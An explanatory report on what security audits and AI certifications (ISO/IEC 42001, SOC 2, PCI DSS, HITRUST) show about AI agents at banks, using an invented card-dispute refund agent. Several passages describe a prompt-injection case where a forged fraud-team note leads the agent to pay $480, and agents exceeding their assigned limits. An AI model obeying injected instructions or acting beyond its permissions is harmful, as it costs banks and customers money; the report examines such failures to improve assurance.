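# Independent security audits and certifications for AI systems in financial services: what they assess and whether they demonstrate safety

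## Audits, attestations and certificates, and why banks ask for them

Banks, insurers and payment firms have begun to run AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. Much of this software comes from outside vendors, and before connecting it to customer accounts, a financial firm will usually ask the vendor for independent evidence that the product is sound. This evidence includes certificates issued by certifying bodies against published standards, reports signed by accountants, and newer documents that cover AI agents in particular. Most of the older documents deal with whether a company manages its affairs properly and keeps intruders out, but the bank wants to know whether one particular agent will behave acceptably with its customers' money.

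This report uses an invented example throughout. A bank buys an agent from a software vendor to handle card disputes, the claims customers file to contest a charge. The agent handles 200,000 disputes a month. It reads the customer's messages, looks up the account and issues refunds of up to $500 without human approval. Even if the agent wrongly pays only one dispute in a thousand, the bank makes 200 bad payments a month, worth up to $100,000 in total.

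A real system at Lloyds Banking Group does related work with much less freedom. A set of cooperating agents helped staff at the British bank with more than 10,600 cases of suspected debit-card fraud over 90 days, according to the Polish news article *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce* (Infor.pl). By the bank's own data, over 90% of the recommended outcomes were correct. Staff still make the final decisions. This matters because an unchecked agent that was right 90% of the time would get 20,000 of the invented bank's disputes wrong every month.

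The best current figures on how many firms use agents come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of these agents advise people. While 46% of firms had agents that act within predefined rules, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The refund agent therefore has a fairly ordinary degree of autonomy, but few firms use agents for the kind of work it does.

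The 80% figure describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, and firms with a lot of AI to report may be more likely to finish a long questionnaire. A worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that a smaller share of industry respondents, 52%, were adopting agents, according to TechInformed (2026), and more than half of those were still at the pilot stage. A firm can also have agents without relying on them heavily. Boston Consulting Group studied 26 systemically important banks and found that agents made up no more than a tenth of the AI systems at 88% of them, according to Infor.pl.

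### What the documents are

An audit is an examination of evidence against criteria set in advance, carried out by someone independent of the work examined. For example, a criterion might require the refund agent's vendor to cut off a departing employee's access within a day. The auditor picks a sample from the list of people who left and compares each person's leaving date with the date their account was closed. If the sampled accounts were closed in time, the vendor meets that criterion. The comparison does not test whether one day is a sensible limit or whether the criteria omit something more important.

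Audits produce two main kinds of document, attestation reports and certificates. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion, after testing, on whether a company's own description of its controls is fair and whether the controls meet the criteria. (A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as the $500 refund limit.) The attestation report banks see most often is SOC 2, which covers the controls of a service company. A certificate is a shorter statement by a certifying body that an organisation, product or service met a named standard within a stated scope. Certifying bodies issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and for AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents.

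An audit's scope is the part of an organisation or system, and the period, that the audit covers. It is the first thing to read, but probably also the easiest to skip. A vendor can show a bank a genuine certificate for its analytics product when the bank is buying its refund agent, which the certificate does not cover. The period matters as much, because an audit that ended in March contains no evidence about a version of the agent released in June. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", which a document about a past period cannot supply alone.

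Anyone can print a certificate, so somebody has to check the certifying bodies. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent to certify against a given standard. The chain runs as follows:

1. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses the certifying body. It reviews the body's procedures and the qualifications of its auditors, and watches some of them at work.
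2. The certifying body audits its client, here the vendor of the refund agent, and issues the certificate.
3. The vendor hands the certificate to the bank, which relies on it when it decides whether to buy.
4. The bank's supervisors may later see the certificate in the bank's files. The bank's customers depend on the result too, though few of them will ever know that it exists.

Each party in the chain looks closely only at the next one down. The accreditation body vouches for the competence of the certifying body and has never seen the refund agent. Accreditation also covers only a particular standard, so a body accredited to issue information-security certificates may not be accredited to issue AI certificates. Some bodies issue certificates with no accreditation at all, so a bank has to check for itself. Accountants who sign attestation reports are not part of this chain. In the United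 States, they need a state licence to sign, and other accountants periodically review their work.

### Four things an assessor can examine

A statement that the vendor has been audited does not specify what the auditor examined. For the refund agent, it could be the vendor as an organisation, the hosted service that delivers the agent, the underlying AI model, or the agent as configured at this bank.

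An assessor who examines the vendor's organisation can find out whether somebody there is responsible for the risk of wrong refunds, whether the vendor assessed that risk before release, and what its staff do when a bank reports a fault. These findings are useful, but they do not include how often refunds go wrong. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, likewise describes certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 as assurance about the governance of AI providers.

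The hosted service consists of the servers, software and working procedures behind the agent. An assessor can establish who can read customers' messages, whether the vendor encrypts account data and logs every refund, and how quickly the service recovers from an outage. A complete log is valuable when something has gone wrong, but checking that it records every refund does not show whether those refunds were correct.

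The bank's vendor often gets the underlying model from another company. Tests on that model can measure how often it invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document. The refund agent may well inherit these tendencies, so the results are relevant to it, but the tests did not include the bank's refund policy, account system or refund tool. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe the data, functions and limitations of a model or system. The Financial Stability Board notes that these may contain no guidance on how a financial institution can integrate the product safely into its own environment.

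The remaining thing to assess is the agent as configured, which combines the model with the vendor's instructions, the bank's refund policy, the tools, the permissions and the limits. An assessor has to test this configured agent to find out whether it pays the same claim twice, whether it lets a customer split a $1,200 claim into three $400 refunds, or whether a message from one customer can lead it to open another customer's account. The assessor needs access to the bank's own installation or a faithful copy, and the findings hold for that installation. A second bank with a different refund policy and account system would need to repeat at least some of the tests.

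A vendor can pay for one audit of its organisation and show the result to every customer, whereas an examination of the configured agent is useful mainly to one bank. Reusable documents are therefore probably more common. They still give limited help with the fourth object, the configured agent, because the bank's own tests of it soon lose their value if the vendor changes its software without review, and an audit of the vendor can reveal that. But good results for the other three objects do not guarantee a good result for the agent, since a careful vendor can run a secure service on a capable model and the bank can still connect the agent to the wrong accounts.

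### Security and safety

A system is secure if it resists attackers and safe if it doesn't cause harm. An attack that costs a customer money is a failure of both, but plenty of harm happens without an attacker.

Prompt injection is a security failure in which text placed in material an AI agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a fraudster files a dispute and includes a line that looks like a note from the bank's fraud team, stating that the team has already approved the claim. The agent mistakes the line for an instruction and pays out $480.

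A safety failure can happen without an attack. Suppose an honest customer disputes a $300 charge and receives a refund. Two days later she writes to ask whether the matter is closed, and the agent treats her message as a new dispute and refunds another $300. Both payments were below the $500 limit, went to the right customer through the approved tool, and were logged. An auditor who tested the access rules, the refund limit and the logging would find them all working.

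The second case is invented, but regulators are considering this type of fault. An annex to the Financial Stability Board's draft gives the example of a financial institution that pairs an agent with a language model for some operational tasks. Because the model's output is probabilistic, an error in it could cause the agent to duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned activities. The institution starts much more cautiously than the invented bank did with its $500. It bars the agent from all financial transactions until it has done more testing, including tests in which reviewers try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits.

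The Board's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, includes both concerns. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its warning that highly autonomous systems may act "outside intended boundaries", which could lead to erroneous actions and data security incidents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board also dropped a line from its draft about treating AI as "synthetic employees". In its place, the Board warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for auditing because procedures written for human clerks may rely on their memory without saying so. A clerk who had already refunded the $300, for example, would probably remember the customer.

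### Why banks ask

A bank that buys an agent remains responsible for what the agent does. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. Legal 500 reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority takes the same position on consumer law in its guidance on customer-facing agents, where it says that using a third-party supplier does not transfer responsibility. If the refund agent turns away valid claims, the regulator will hold the bank responsible, though the bank may then recover some of its losses from the vendor under their contract.

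So the bank has good reason to look inside the product, but it usually can't see much. In the UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Yet third-party systems made up 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, as DIGIT reports.

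Outside documents fill part of the gap, because a large bank has far too many suppliers to inspect each one in depth, and a vendor with hundreds of customers could hardly host an inspection team from each. Vendors also have trade secrets, and an independent auditor can examine material that the vendor would not send to a customer. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms in the survey relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems. "Vendor assurance" can cover a vendor's own answers to a questionnaire as well as an independent audit, so the 81% does not measure how many firms hold an auditor's report.

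Purchasing departments have for years routinely asked vendors for SOC 2 reports and for certification under PCI DSS, the security standard for payment-card data. FinTech Global's *ISO 42001 becomes new baseline for AI vendor trust* describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as the new addition to these requests. The article relays the views of Theta Lake, which sells compliance software to financial firms, so its claim that the certificate is becoming a baseline deserves some skepticism.

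The more careful banks treat the documents as one input among several. The Financial Stability Board describes internationally active banks that ask vendors for standard disclosures. Where the answers are incomplete, these banks may accept an outside attestation, demand an indemnity or run their own tests. A bank that cannot get enough assurance can limit the agent to low-risk work, add more human oversight or decline to buy it. For the refund agent, this might mean a $50 limit for the first few months, with staff approving larger refunds.

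Banks also need evidence to show their examiners, the supervisory staff who inspect them, often long after the purchase. A certificate or attestation report on file is dated evidence that the bank looked into the vendor before it signed. Examiners reviewing an AI agent are likely to want more than that. On TechInformed's reading, the Board's draft concerns whether a firm can show what an agent was allowed to do, which data and tools it used, where it needed human approval, what action it took and what record remains. For a disputed refund, most of that information has to come from the installed agent's logs and monitoring. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

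## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the vendor as an organisation. A certifying body issues it after auditing the vendor's management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews the vendor uses to manage AI.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 (ISO, 2023). Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote it. The European standards body CEN approved it as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, but this does not settle what status a certificate has under the EU AI Act. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so the bank could seek a certificate for its own use of the agent too.

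### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same titles and order as those in ISO's quality and information security standards. The three standards also share much of their wording, which is probably why ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to decide whether climate change is relevant to them.

- **Clause 4, context.** The organisation works out its role (developer, provider or user of AI), who has a stake in its AI systems, and what the management system will cover.
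- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The organisation assesses risks, chooses controls, assesses the effects on people and sets objectives.
- **Clause 7, support.** It provides resources, competent staff and documentation.
- **Clause 8, operation.** It carries out the assessments and controls that it planned.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** It monitors results and audits itself, and its managers review what they learn.
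- **Clause 10, improvement.** It corrects failures and removes their causes.

Clause 6 contains most of the requirements specific to AI. The organisation first writes its own criteria for which risks it will accept. It then estimates the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation chooses controls to reduce it. Designated managers approve the plan for these controls and accept any remaining risk.

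The related AI impact assessment concentrates on people outside the organisation. ISO requires it to cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" in the setting where the system will run. For the refund agent, the vendor would have to consider honest customers whose claims the agent rejects and fraudsters who will try to talk it into paying. An assessment that never mentions fraudsters probably fails this requirement, and a competent auditor should notice the omission.

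Annex A of the standard is a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives, ranging from data governance to dealings with suppliers, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide by the consultancy RiskProfs. The organisation checks its own controls against the list for omissions, but it doesn't have to adopt every control listed. In a statement of applicability, it lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A vendor that buys its model from another company might exclude controls on training data because it doesn't train models itself. Two certified vendors can therefore have quite different sets of controls.

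An organisation can also have a control that does not work. ISO acknowledges in a note to its definition of "control" that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

### From scope to certificate

KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) describes the audit procedure of the accounting firm's Swiss certifying body. Other accredited bodies work in much the same order because they follow the same international rules.

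The audit begins with the scope, in which the vendor defines which AI systems, services, sites and units the management system covers. The scope can be narrow. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can count as the organisation. The refund agent's vendor could therefore seek certification for the team that builds the agent and leave out the team that configures it for each bank. The AIQI Consortium adds that a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational if its procedures, policies and governance structures are in place and it can show evidence of them. The vendor might therefore be certified before the agent has handled many real disputes, if any.

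Stage 1 is a document review. The auditors check that the policy, the scope, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability meet the standard's requirements. If a required document is missing or obviously inadequate, the vendor must fix this before it can get the certificate.

Stage 2 tests whether the vendor does what its documents say. The auditors interview the people responsible for the systems, look at how controls operate in the technical environment, and examine monitoring, internal audits and management reviews. They do much of this by sampling. For example, the vendor's procedure might require a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. If the vendor made 120 changes in the past six months, an auditor might check 15 of them for the approval and leave the other 105 unexamined. If an approval is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity,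 which is a failure to fulfil a requirement.

The vendor then has to correct the nonconformity. Adding the missing approval afterwards isn't enough, because the standard defines a corrective action as one that removes the cause and prevents a recurrence. The vendor would need to find out how an engineer was able to release an unapproved change and perhaps alter the release software to block such releases. It sends evidence of the fix to the certifying body, which may check again before making its decision.

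KPMG's certificates are valid for three years. Auditors return every year for a surveillance audit, when they check a selection of controls and whether the organisation has reassessed its AI risks. A recertification audit follows in the third year. The vendor will release most of its software between audits.

### Who may issue the certificate

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifying bodies, in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. Before then, the only published rules certifiers had were the general ones. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from the British Standards Institution, calls this "a new certification market", so some auditors will have had little practice with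 these audits.

The final draft, which ISO (2025) prepared in January 2025, contains detailed rules on competence. The certifying body must define what its auditors need to know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business. It must also match the team to the "technical area", a combination of the type of AI and its application. For the refund agent, the team would need to understand both language models and card disputes. One person rarely knows all of this, so the required knowledge can be spread across the team.

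The draft also bars a certifying body from providing its certification clients with consultancy on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from doing their internal audits, even under another name. This rule matters because large firms sell both kinds of service. KPMG, for example, offers to help organisations close gaps and build a management system that can pass, and it also issues certificates. A bank can reasonably ask a vendor who helped it prepare for certification and whether the same firm audited it.

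Another rule in ISO's draft requires certifying bodies to carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. The insurance covers damage that follows from a failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note, is not product liability cover, so a bank shouldn't expect the certifier's insurer to pay for the agent's bad refunds.

The length of an audit depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the client's management system, according to the AIQI Consortium. In the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO bases audit time partly on the number of people who develop and run the AI, then adjusts it for other factors. A vendor with 40 such people may therefore get a fairly short audit even if its agent handles 200,000 disputes a month for one bank alone.

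### The refund agent's records

Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, distinguishes documents that tell staff what to do from records that prove they did it. Stage 2 depends mainly on the records. For the refund agent, an auditor would probably sample these:

| Record | What the auditor looks for | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI systems | An entry for the agent, with its purpose, underlying model and named owner | How well the owner understands the agent |
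| Risk and impact assessments | Dated assessments that include wrong refunds and misuse by fraudsters | Whether the estimated likelihoods are right |
| Statement of applicability | A reason for each control the vendor included or left out | Whether those controls work at this bank |
| Validation report for the current release | Test criteria, results and a signature | Whether the criteria and test cases were demanding enough |
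| Change records | Approval of each sampled change | What the change did to refund decisions |
| Incident log | An investigation and a correction for each sampled incident | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Supplier file | A review of the company that supplies the model | How the model responds to this bank's customers |

The validation report comes closest to addressing the bank's real concern. An Annex A control on testing requires the organisation to document its testing procedures and specify how and when it will use them, according to *A.6.2.4*, a paraphrase by the software vendor Cyberday. The organisation decides what result is good enough.

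Suppose the vendor requires the agent to get at least 98% of test disputes right. In testing before the June release, the agent gets 493 of 500 right, or 98.6%, and the product manager signs the report. The risk assessment lists prompt injection and rates the loss per case as small because of the $500 limit, and a director has accepted the remaining risk. The auditor reads all this, interviews the director, finds that everyone followed the procedures, and recommends certification.

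In July a fraudster uses the forged fraud-team note, and the agent pays out $480. The auditor made no mistake, because the vendor had considered the danger, tested the agent against its own chosen criteria and accepted the remaining risk, as the standard requires. The standard sets no pass mark for an agent's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of wrong refunds or a minimum resistance to prompt injection.

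The missing pass mark makes a large difference at the bank's volume. If the agent gets 1.4% of live disputes wrong, as it did in the test, it will make 2,800 wrong decisions a month. A competing vendor could set its criterion at 90%, only just meet it, and hold an identical certificate, even though its agent would make about 20,000 wrong decisions a month. An auditor might object that 90% is inconsistent with the competitor's own AI policy, but could not point to a figure in the standard.

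The vendor's response to the fraud may count in its favour at the next surveillance audit. If the bank reports the fraud and the vendor logs the report, finds the cause and adds similar messages to its tests, the vendor has done what clause 10 requires. This doesn't recover the $480, but it is of some use to the bank because the same trick is less likely to work again.

### What vendors say about their certificates

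The Paypers reported that Corlytics, which sells software for keeping up with financial regulation, obtained the certificate with "zero non-conformities" and thereby set a new benchmark for "secure and ethical AI integration" in its sector. "Zero non-conformities" means that the auditors found no unmet requirement in what they examined. A competitor that had three nonconformities and corrected them would receive the same certificate. The audit doesn't rank companies, so it cannot show that Corlytics set a benchmark.

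The certificate confirms that Corlytics' management system met the standard within its scope. The Paypers reports that the system covers six business areas; a narrower one would leave more of the company unexamined. Organisations choose their own controls under ISO/IEC 42001 and can exclude any if they justify doing so, so the article is wrong to say that the standard mandates strict controls over bias and ethical use. Corlytics processes over 30 million pages of regulation a year, but the certificate does not state how often its software misreads a page, which a bank relying on the software would want to know.

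In A-Team Insight's *Theta Lake Touts First-of-its-Kind ISO Certification for AI Comms Data Trust*, Theta Lake's general counsel, Marc Gilman, generously called the company's certificate "a gold standard" that showed independent validation of the rigour behind AI systems. He also said that it provides baseline competencies for the "internal processes and procedures" used to develop and deploy AI products, which is much closer to what the auditors examine. A management-system certificate shows only how the company manages the AI in its communications-archiving platform, but the article describes the certificate as being for the platform itself, so a reader could easily think the auditors had tested the platform.

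### The case for the certificate, and EthicAI's objection

The best argument for the standard is that many failures come from ordinary management lapses. A vendor that keeps no list of its AI systems may not know which of its customers run a faulty version. If nobody is responsible for the refund agent, a bank's report of double refunds can sit in a support inbox for weeks while the same fault costs other banks money. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to assign responsibilities, monitor results and correct failures, and an external auditor checks every year. In the UK survey, almost all the firms had AI policies but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, so requiring both addresses a real weakness.

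Buyers also gain a common basis for comparison, since they can ask every supplier for the same certificate. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page promoting its certification service, mentions the certificate's value in tenders, along with clear responsibilities for AI decisions and consistent handling of risk. More than 100 organisations are working with BSI towards certification. It is less clear whether certified companies' AI systems go wrong less often. KPMG lists improved quality and reliability among the benefits but gives no figures, and both firms earn money from certification.

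The British assurance firm EthicAI argued the opposite in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, objecting that the standard "does not test whether a specific model's oversight actually functions". It wants assurance for the financial sector to examine each use of AI separately and to tie every conclusion to evidence that a supervisor can see.

The refund agent illustrates the objection. Refunds above $500 need staff approval. An auditor could take 30 of these refunds and confirm that somebody approved each one, but the sample would look just as good if staff approved every request within four seconds without reading it. To find out whether the approval step catches bad refunds, the assessor would need something like EthicAI's proposal, which includes measuring the quality of oversight by customer outcomes and, for critical uses, having reviewers form their own view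 before they see the AI's recommendation. The approving staff also work for the bank, so an audit of the vendor would probably not include them.

EthicAI sells this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in finding the certificate inadequate. But its claim is supported by organisations with the opposite interest, which also treat management systems and AI products as separate things to assess. ISO's introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a product-certification scheme, which has its own standard, can make use of a management-system certificate. KPMG offers model validation as a separate service that includes testing a model's outputs. EthicAI's objection is perhaps a little too strong if it suggests that auditors only read policies, since at stage 2 they also check that controls operate. However, they check only a sample, mostly against procedures that the vendor wrote.

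EthicAI is right about what the certificate leaves untested, but the certificate is still useful. If two agents did equally well in the bank's own tests, the bank should probably prefer the one from a certified vendor, because any agent will develop faults after the purchase and a certified vendor is more likely to find and fix them. But the bank can't estimate from the certificate alone how many of its 200,000 monthly disputes an agent will mishandle.

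The bank can learn more by asking for the documents that support the certificate. The standard requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", and allows it to share the results of its impact assessment. The bank should ask for both, along with the validation criteria and results for the release it will run. A certified vendor should already have these on file, so a refusal to share even a summary would be a bad sign.

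## SOC 2, PCI DSS and other security reports

A bank can learn far more about a vendor from a full SOC 2 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the SOC 2 auditor lists the tests and describes any failures. Most of this information is about the hosted service behind the refund agent, with very little about the agent's decisions.

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the rules, and an independent accounting firm examines the vendor and signs the report. The report is an attestation, not a certificate, as the software-architecture project arc42 notes in *SOC 2*, so "SOC 2 certified" is the wrong term.

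### How a SOC 2 examination works

The auditor judges the vendor against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add the others, according to Pierce's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (2026), a guide by a practising auditor. A vendor can therefore leave out processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes transactions completely and accurately.

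The criteria are broad. One requires a company to remove access that people no longer need, but lets the company set the deadline. The AICPA acknowledges in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) that applying the criteria "requires judgment", and it lists points of focus to help. These are important characteristics of each criterion, but a company doesn't have to satisfy every one. The AICPA last revised the criteria in 2022, according to arc42, before most of today's AI agents existed.

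The vendor first writes a description of its service, including the software, staff, procedures and what it has promised its customers. A comparison in the US Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022) shows that the AICPA has separate criteria for judging whether this description is adequate. The bank should check that the description includes the refund agent.

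Managers then sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. The auditor tests these claims and gives an opinion. The AICPA's example of a complete report, *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), contains the assertion, the description, the auditor's report, and a list of tests with their results.

A type 1 report assesses whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on one date. The auditor might find that on 30 June the vendor had a suitable procedure for closing the accounts of departing staff. A type 2 report also assesses whether the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months. In this example, the auditor would check whether the vendor followed the procedure when people left. A bank should nearly always ask for type 2. A type 1 report is mainly useful when a vendor is too new to have a record.

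Managers at the British technology company ANS (2025) asserted that its controls operated effectively enough from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 to provide "reasonable assurance" that it had achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Each company makes its own commitments, so if the refund agent's vendor has promised to keep data confidential but nothing about correct refunds, a favourable opinion does not cover whether refunds are correct.

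ANS also made its assertion conditional on controls at its customers and at certain suppliers, which reports call subservice organisations. The company that provides the refund agent's underlying model may well be one. If so, the vendor's auditor can leave the model provider's controls out, and the bank needs a separate report on that provider.

The auditor tests many of the vendor's controls by sampling. Suppose the vendor makes thousands of changes to its software a year and skips the required approval for 5% of them. A random sample of 25 changes would contain no unapproved changes about 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). A clean result from a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that a control almost never fails, though it is decent evidence that the control usually works.

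### Reading a report with an exception

An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control did not work as the vendor described. Suppose the refund agent's vendor gives the bank a type 2 report covering July 2025 to June 2026. The opinion near the front is favourable. Much later in the report, the auditor describes testing a control meant to close departing employees' accounts within one day. The auditor checked 25 of the 60 people who left and found two whose accounts had stayed open, one for 9 days and the other for 41.

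The auditor could still give a favourable opinion because it concerns whether the vendor met the criteria, and several controls may support one criterion. Here the vendor also reviewed all accounts every quarter, and the auditor may have decided that this review limited the damage. If the failure had been serious enough to leave a criterion unmet, the auditor would have qualified the opinion, which means approving everything except the stated problem. Widespread failures can lead to an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. The AICPA also has a model for this, the *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* in which the auditor disclaims an opinion because of a scope limitation.

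The bank has to decide whether the exception matters to it, since the auditor did not. It would help most to know what the two accounts gave access to. If that was only the office calendar, the bank can ignore them. If either account could be used to edit the agent's instructions, a former employee had 41 days to change how the agent treats every customer's claim, and the bank should ask the vendor for that account's activity log.

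Two failures are more serious than they look, because the auditor checked only 25 of the 60 leavers. At the same 8% rate, there would be about five failures among all 60, and the sample is too small to rule out ten. The bank can ask the vendor to check the other 35, which should take an afternoon.

The vendor will usually have written a response. Here, the vendor says it automated the closing of accounts in July 2026, after the period ended, so the auditor has not tested the new software and the bank has only the vendor's word. The bank could ask for the names of everyone who has left since July and the dates their accounts closed. Vendors also issue bridge letters, in which they state that nothing important has changed since the period ended. Auditors normally haven't examined those either.

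The bank should also read the list of controls that the vendor leaves to customers. Centraleyes' *What Does a SOC 2 Report Look Like?* gives the example of a vendor that encrypts stored data but relies on the customer to enforce strong passwords. For the refund agent, the list might include setting the $500 limit correctly and removing former bank staff's access to the approval screen. If the bank neglects these controls, it could lose money through the agent even if all the vendor's controls work.

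A report with an exception is not necessarily worse than one without. An auditor who checks the accounts of 60 former employees is more likely to find one that was never closed than an auditor who checks five, so the bank should compare the tests as well as the results.

### PCI DSS for an agent that handles card data

In 2006, five card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which is responsible for PCI DSS (Cheney, 2010, *Heartland Payment Systems*, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia). Anyone who takes part in card payments has to comply with the standard. Larger firms hire a qualified security assessor, a company approved to check compliance, while many smaller ones assess themselves.

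The data the refund agent receives largely determines whether it falls within the standard. If it can read full card numbers, the assessor has to include it and the systems connected to it. The bank could reduce both the risk and the work of the assessment by giving the agent only part of the card number, or a token, which is a substitute for the number that is useless to a thief elsewhere. The Council recommends considering such substitutes in *AI Principles*, its guidance page on AI in payment systems.

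The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and contains nothing about AI agents, according to Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment-software project jPOS. The Council says the existing requirements apply to AI systems anyway. Requirement 7, for example, limits access to what a job needs, so an assessor could object if the refund agent could open every cardholder's record when it needed only those in dispute. Requirement 10 covers logging, and the Council adds that logs should, where possible, include the prompts and the reasoning that led to an output.

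Some of the Council's advice goes well beyond protecting stored card numbers. The Council advises firms to defend AI systems against prompt injection, including attacks aimed at fraudulent payments, and to keep checking that the systems work as expected, because the same input can produce different outputs. It also suggests treating an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when planning for incidents. These measures would help with the refund agent. But the Council says its principles are only guidance, so an assessor can fail a vendor for neglecting them only where the standard itself requires the same thing.

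The Council advises against letting AI perform operations that require someone to accept formal responsibility, such as management-level approvals, though AI may contribute to an approval decision and act on it afterwards. This restriction is awkward for the bank, but the bank could argue that a manager approved all refunds up to $500 in advance. The Council allows something similar for software patches, where a blanket approval may be enough if the risk analysis supports it, but it does not discuss refunds.

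PCI DSS also requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the systems. These tests are stronger evidence than a sample of approvals because a tester can find a weakness that nobody wrote down. However, the testers are looking for ways to reach card data, and a fraudster can talk the agent into a $480 refund without seeing anyone's card number. Even an honest and skilled tester could therefore miss the problem.

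### ISO/IEC 27001, HITRUST and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Certification works much as it does for ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate gives the bank some confidence that the vendor handles security in an orderly way. Unlike a type 2 SOC 2 report, it does not include the auditor's list of tests and results.

HITRUST, an American organisation that runs its own security certification, comes closer to assessing the AI agent itself. Its AI security assessment contains up to 44 requirements and covers 13 threats, according to HITRUST's specification. These apply to the model and the AI platform as well as the ordinary computer systems. The threats include prompt injection and "excessive agency", which broadly means giving an AI system more freedom or access than it needs. A vendor can seek the AI certificate alone or together with a general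 HITRUST assessment, according to HITRUST's *Building Trust in AI*.

A requirement to defend against prompt injection does not measure how often the defence fails. *HITRUST Certification*, by the security company SISA, describes an examination of policies, procedures and technical configurations, followed by scoring, correction of any gaps and submission to HITRUST. The refund agent's vendor could show that it filters incoming messages for suspicious instructions, but someone would have to send the forged note from the fraud team to find out whether the filter catches it. The bank should also check which HITRUST document it has received, because, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, HITRUST's separate AI risk management assessment, which has 51 controls, does not lead to a certificate.

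The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs STAR for AI, a programme based on a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* gives auditors procedures for judging whether a company has implemented these controls effectively in an AI application. As with the Alliance's older programme for cloud services, a bank should check whether an entry records an outside audit or the vendor's own answers.

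| Document | Object assessed | Main evidence | Assessor | Period covered | Is AI behaviour tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 1 | Design of controls over a hosted service | Description, documents, interviews | Independent accounting firm | One date | No |
| SOC 2 type 2 | Design and operation of those controls | The same, plus sampled records | Independent accounting firm | Often 6 to 12 months | Not normally |
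| PCI DSS | Systems that handle card data or connect to it | Records, configurations, scans, penetration tests | Qualified assessor, or the firm itself | Yearly validation | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Policies, risk assessments, sampled records | Certifying body | Three-year certificate with yearly audits | No |
| HITRUST AI security | Security of a deployed AI system | Policies, procedures, configurations | Outside assessor, with review by HITRUST | Same validity as the underlying HITRUST assessment | Mainly controls against attacks, not rates of failure |
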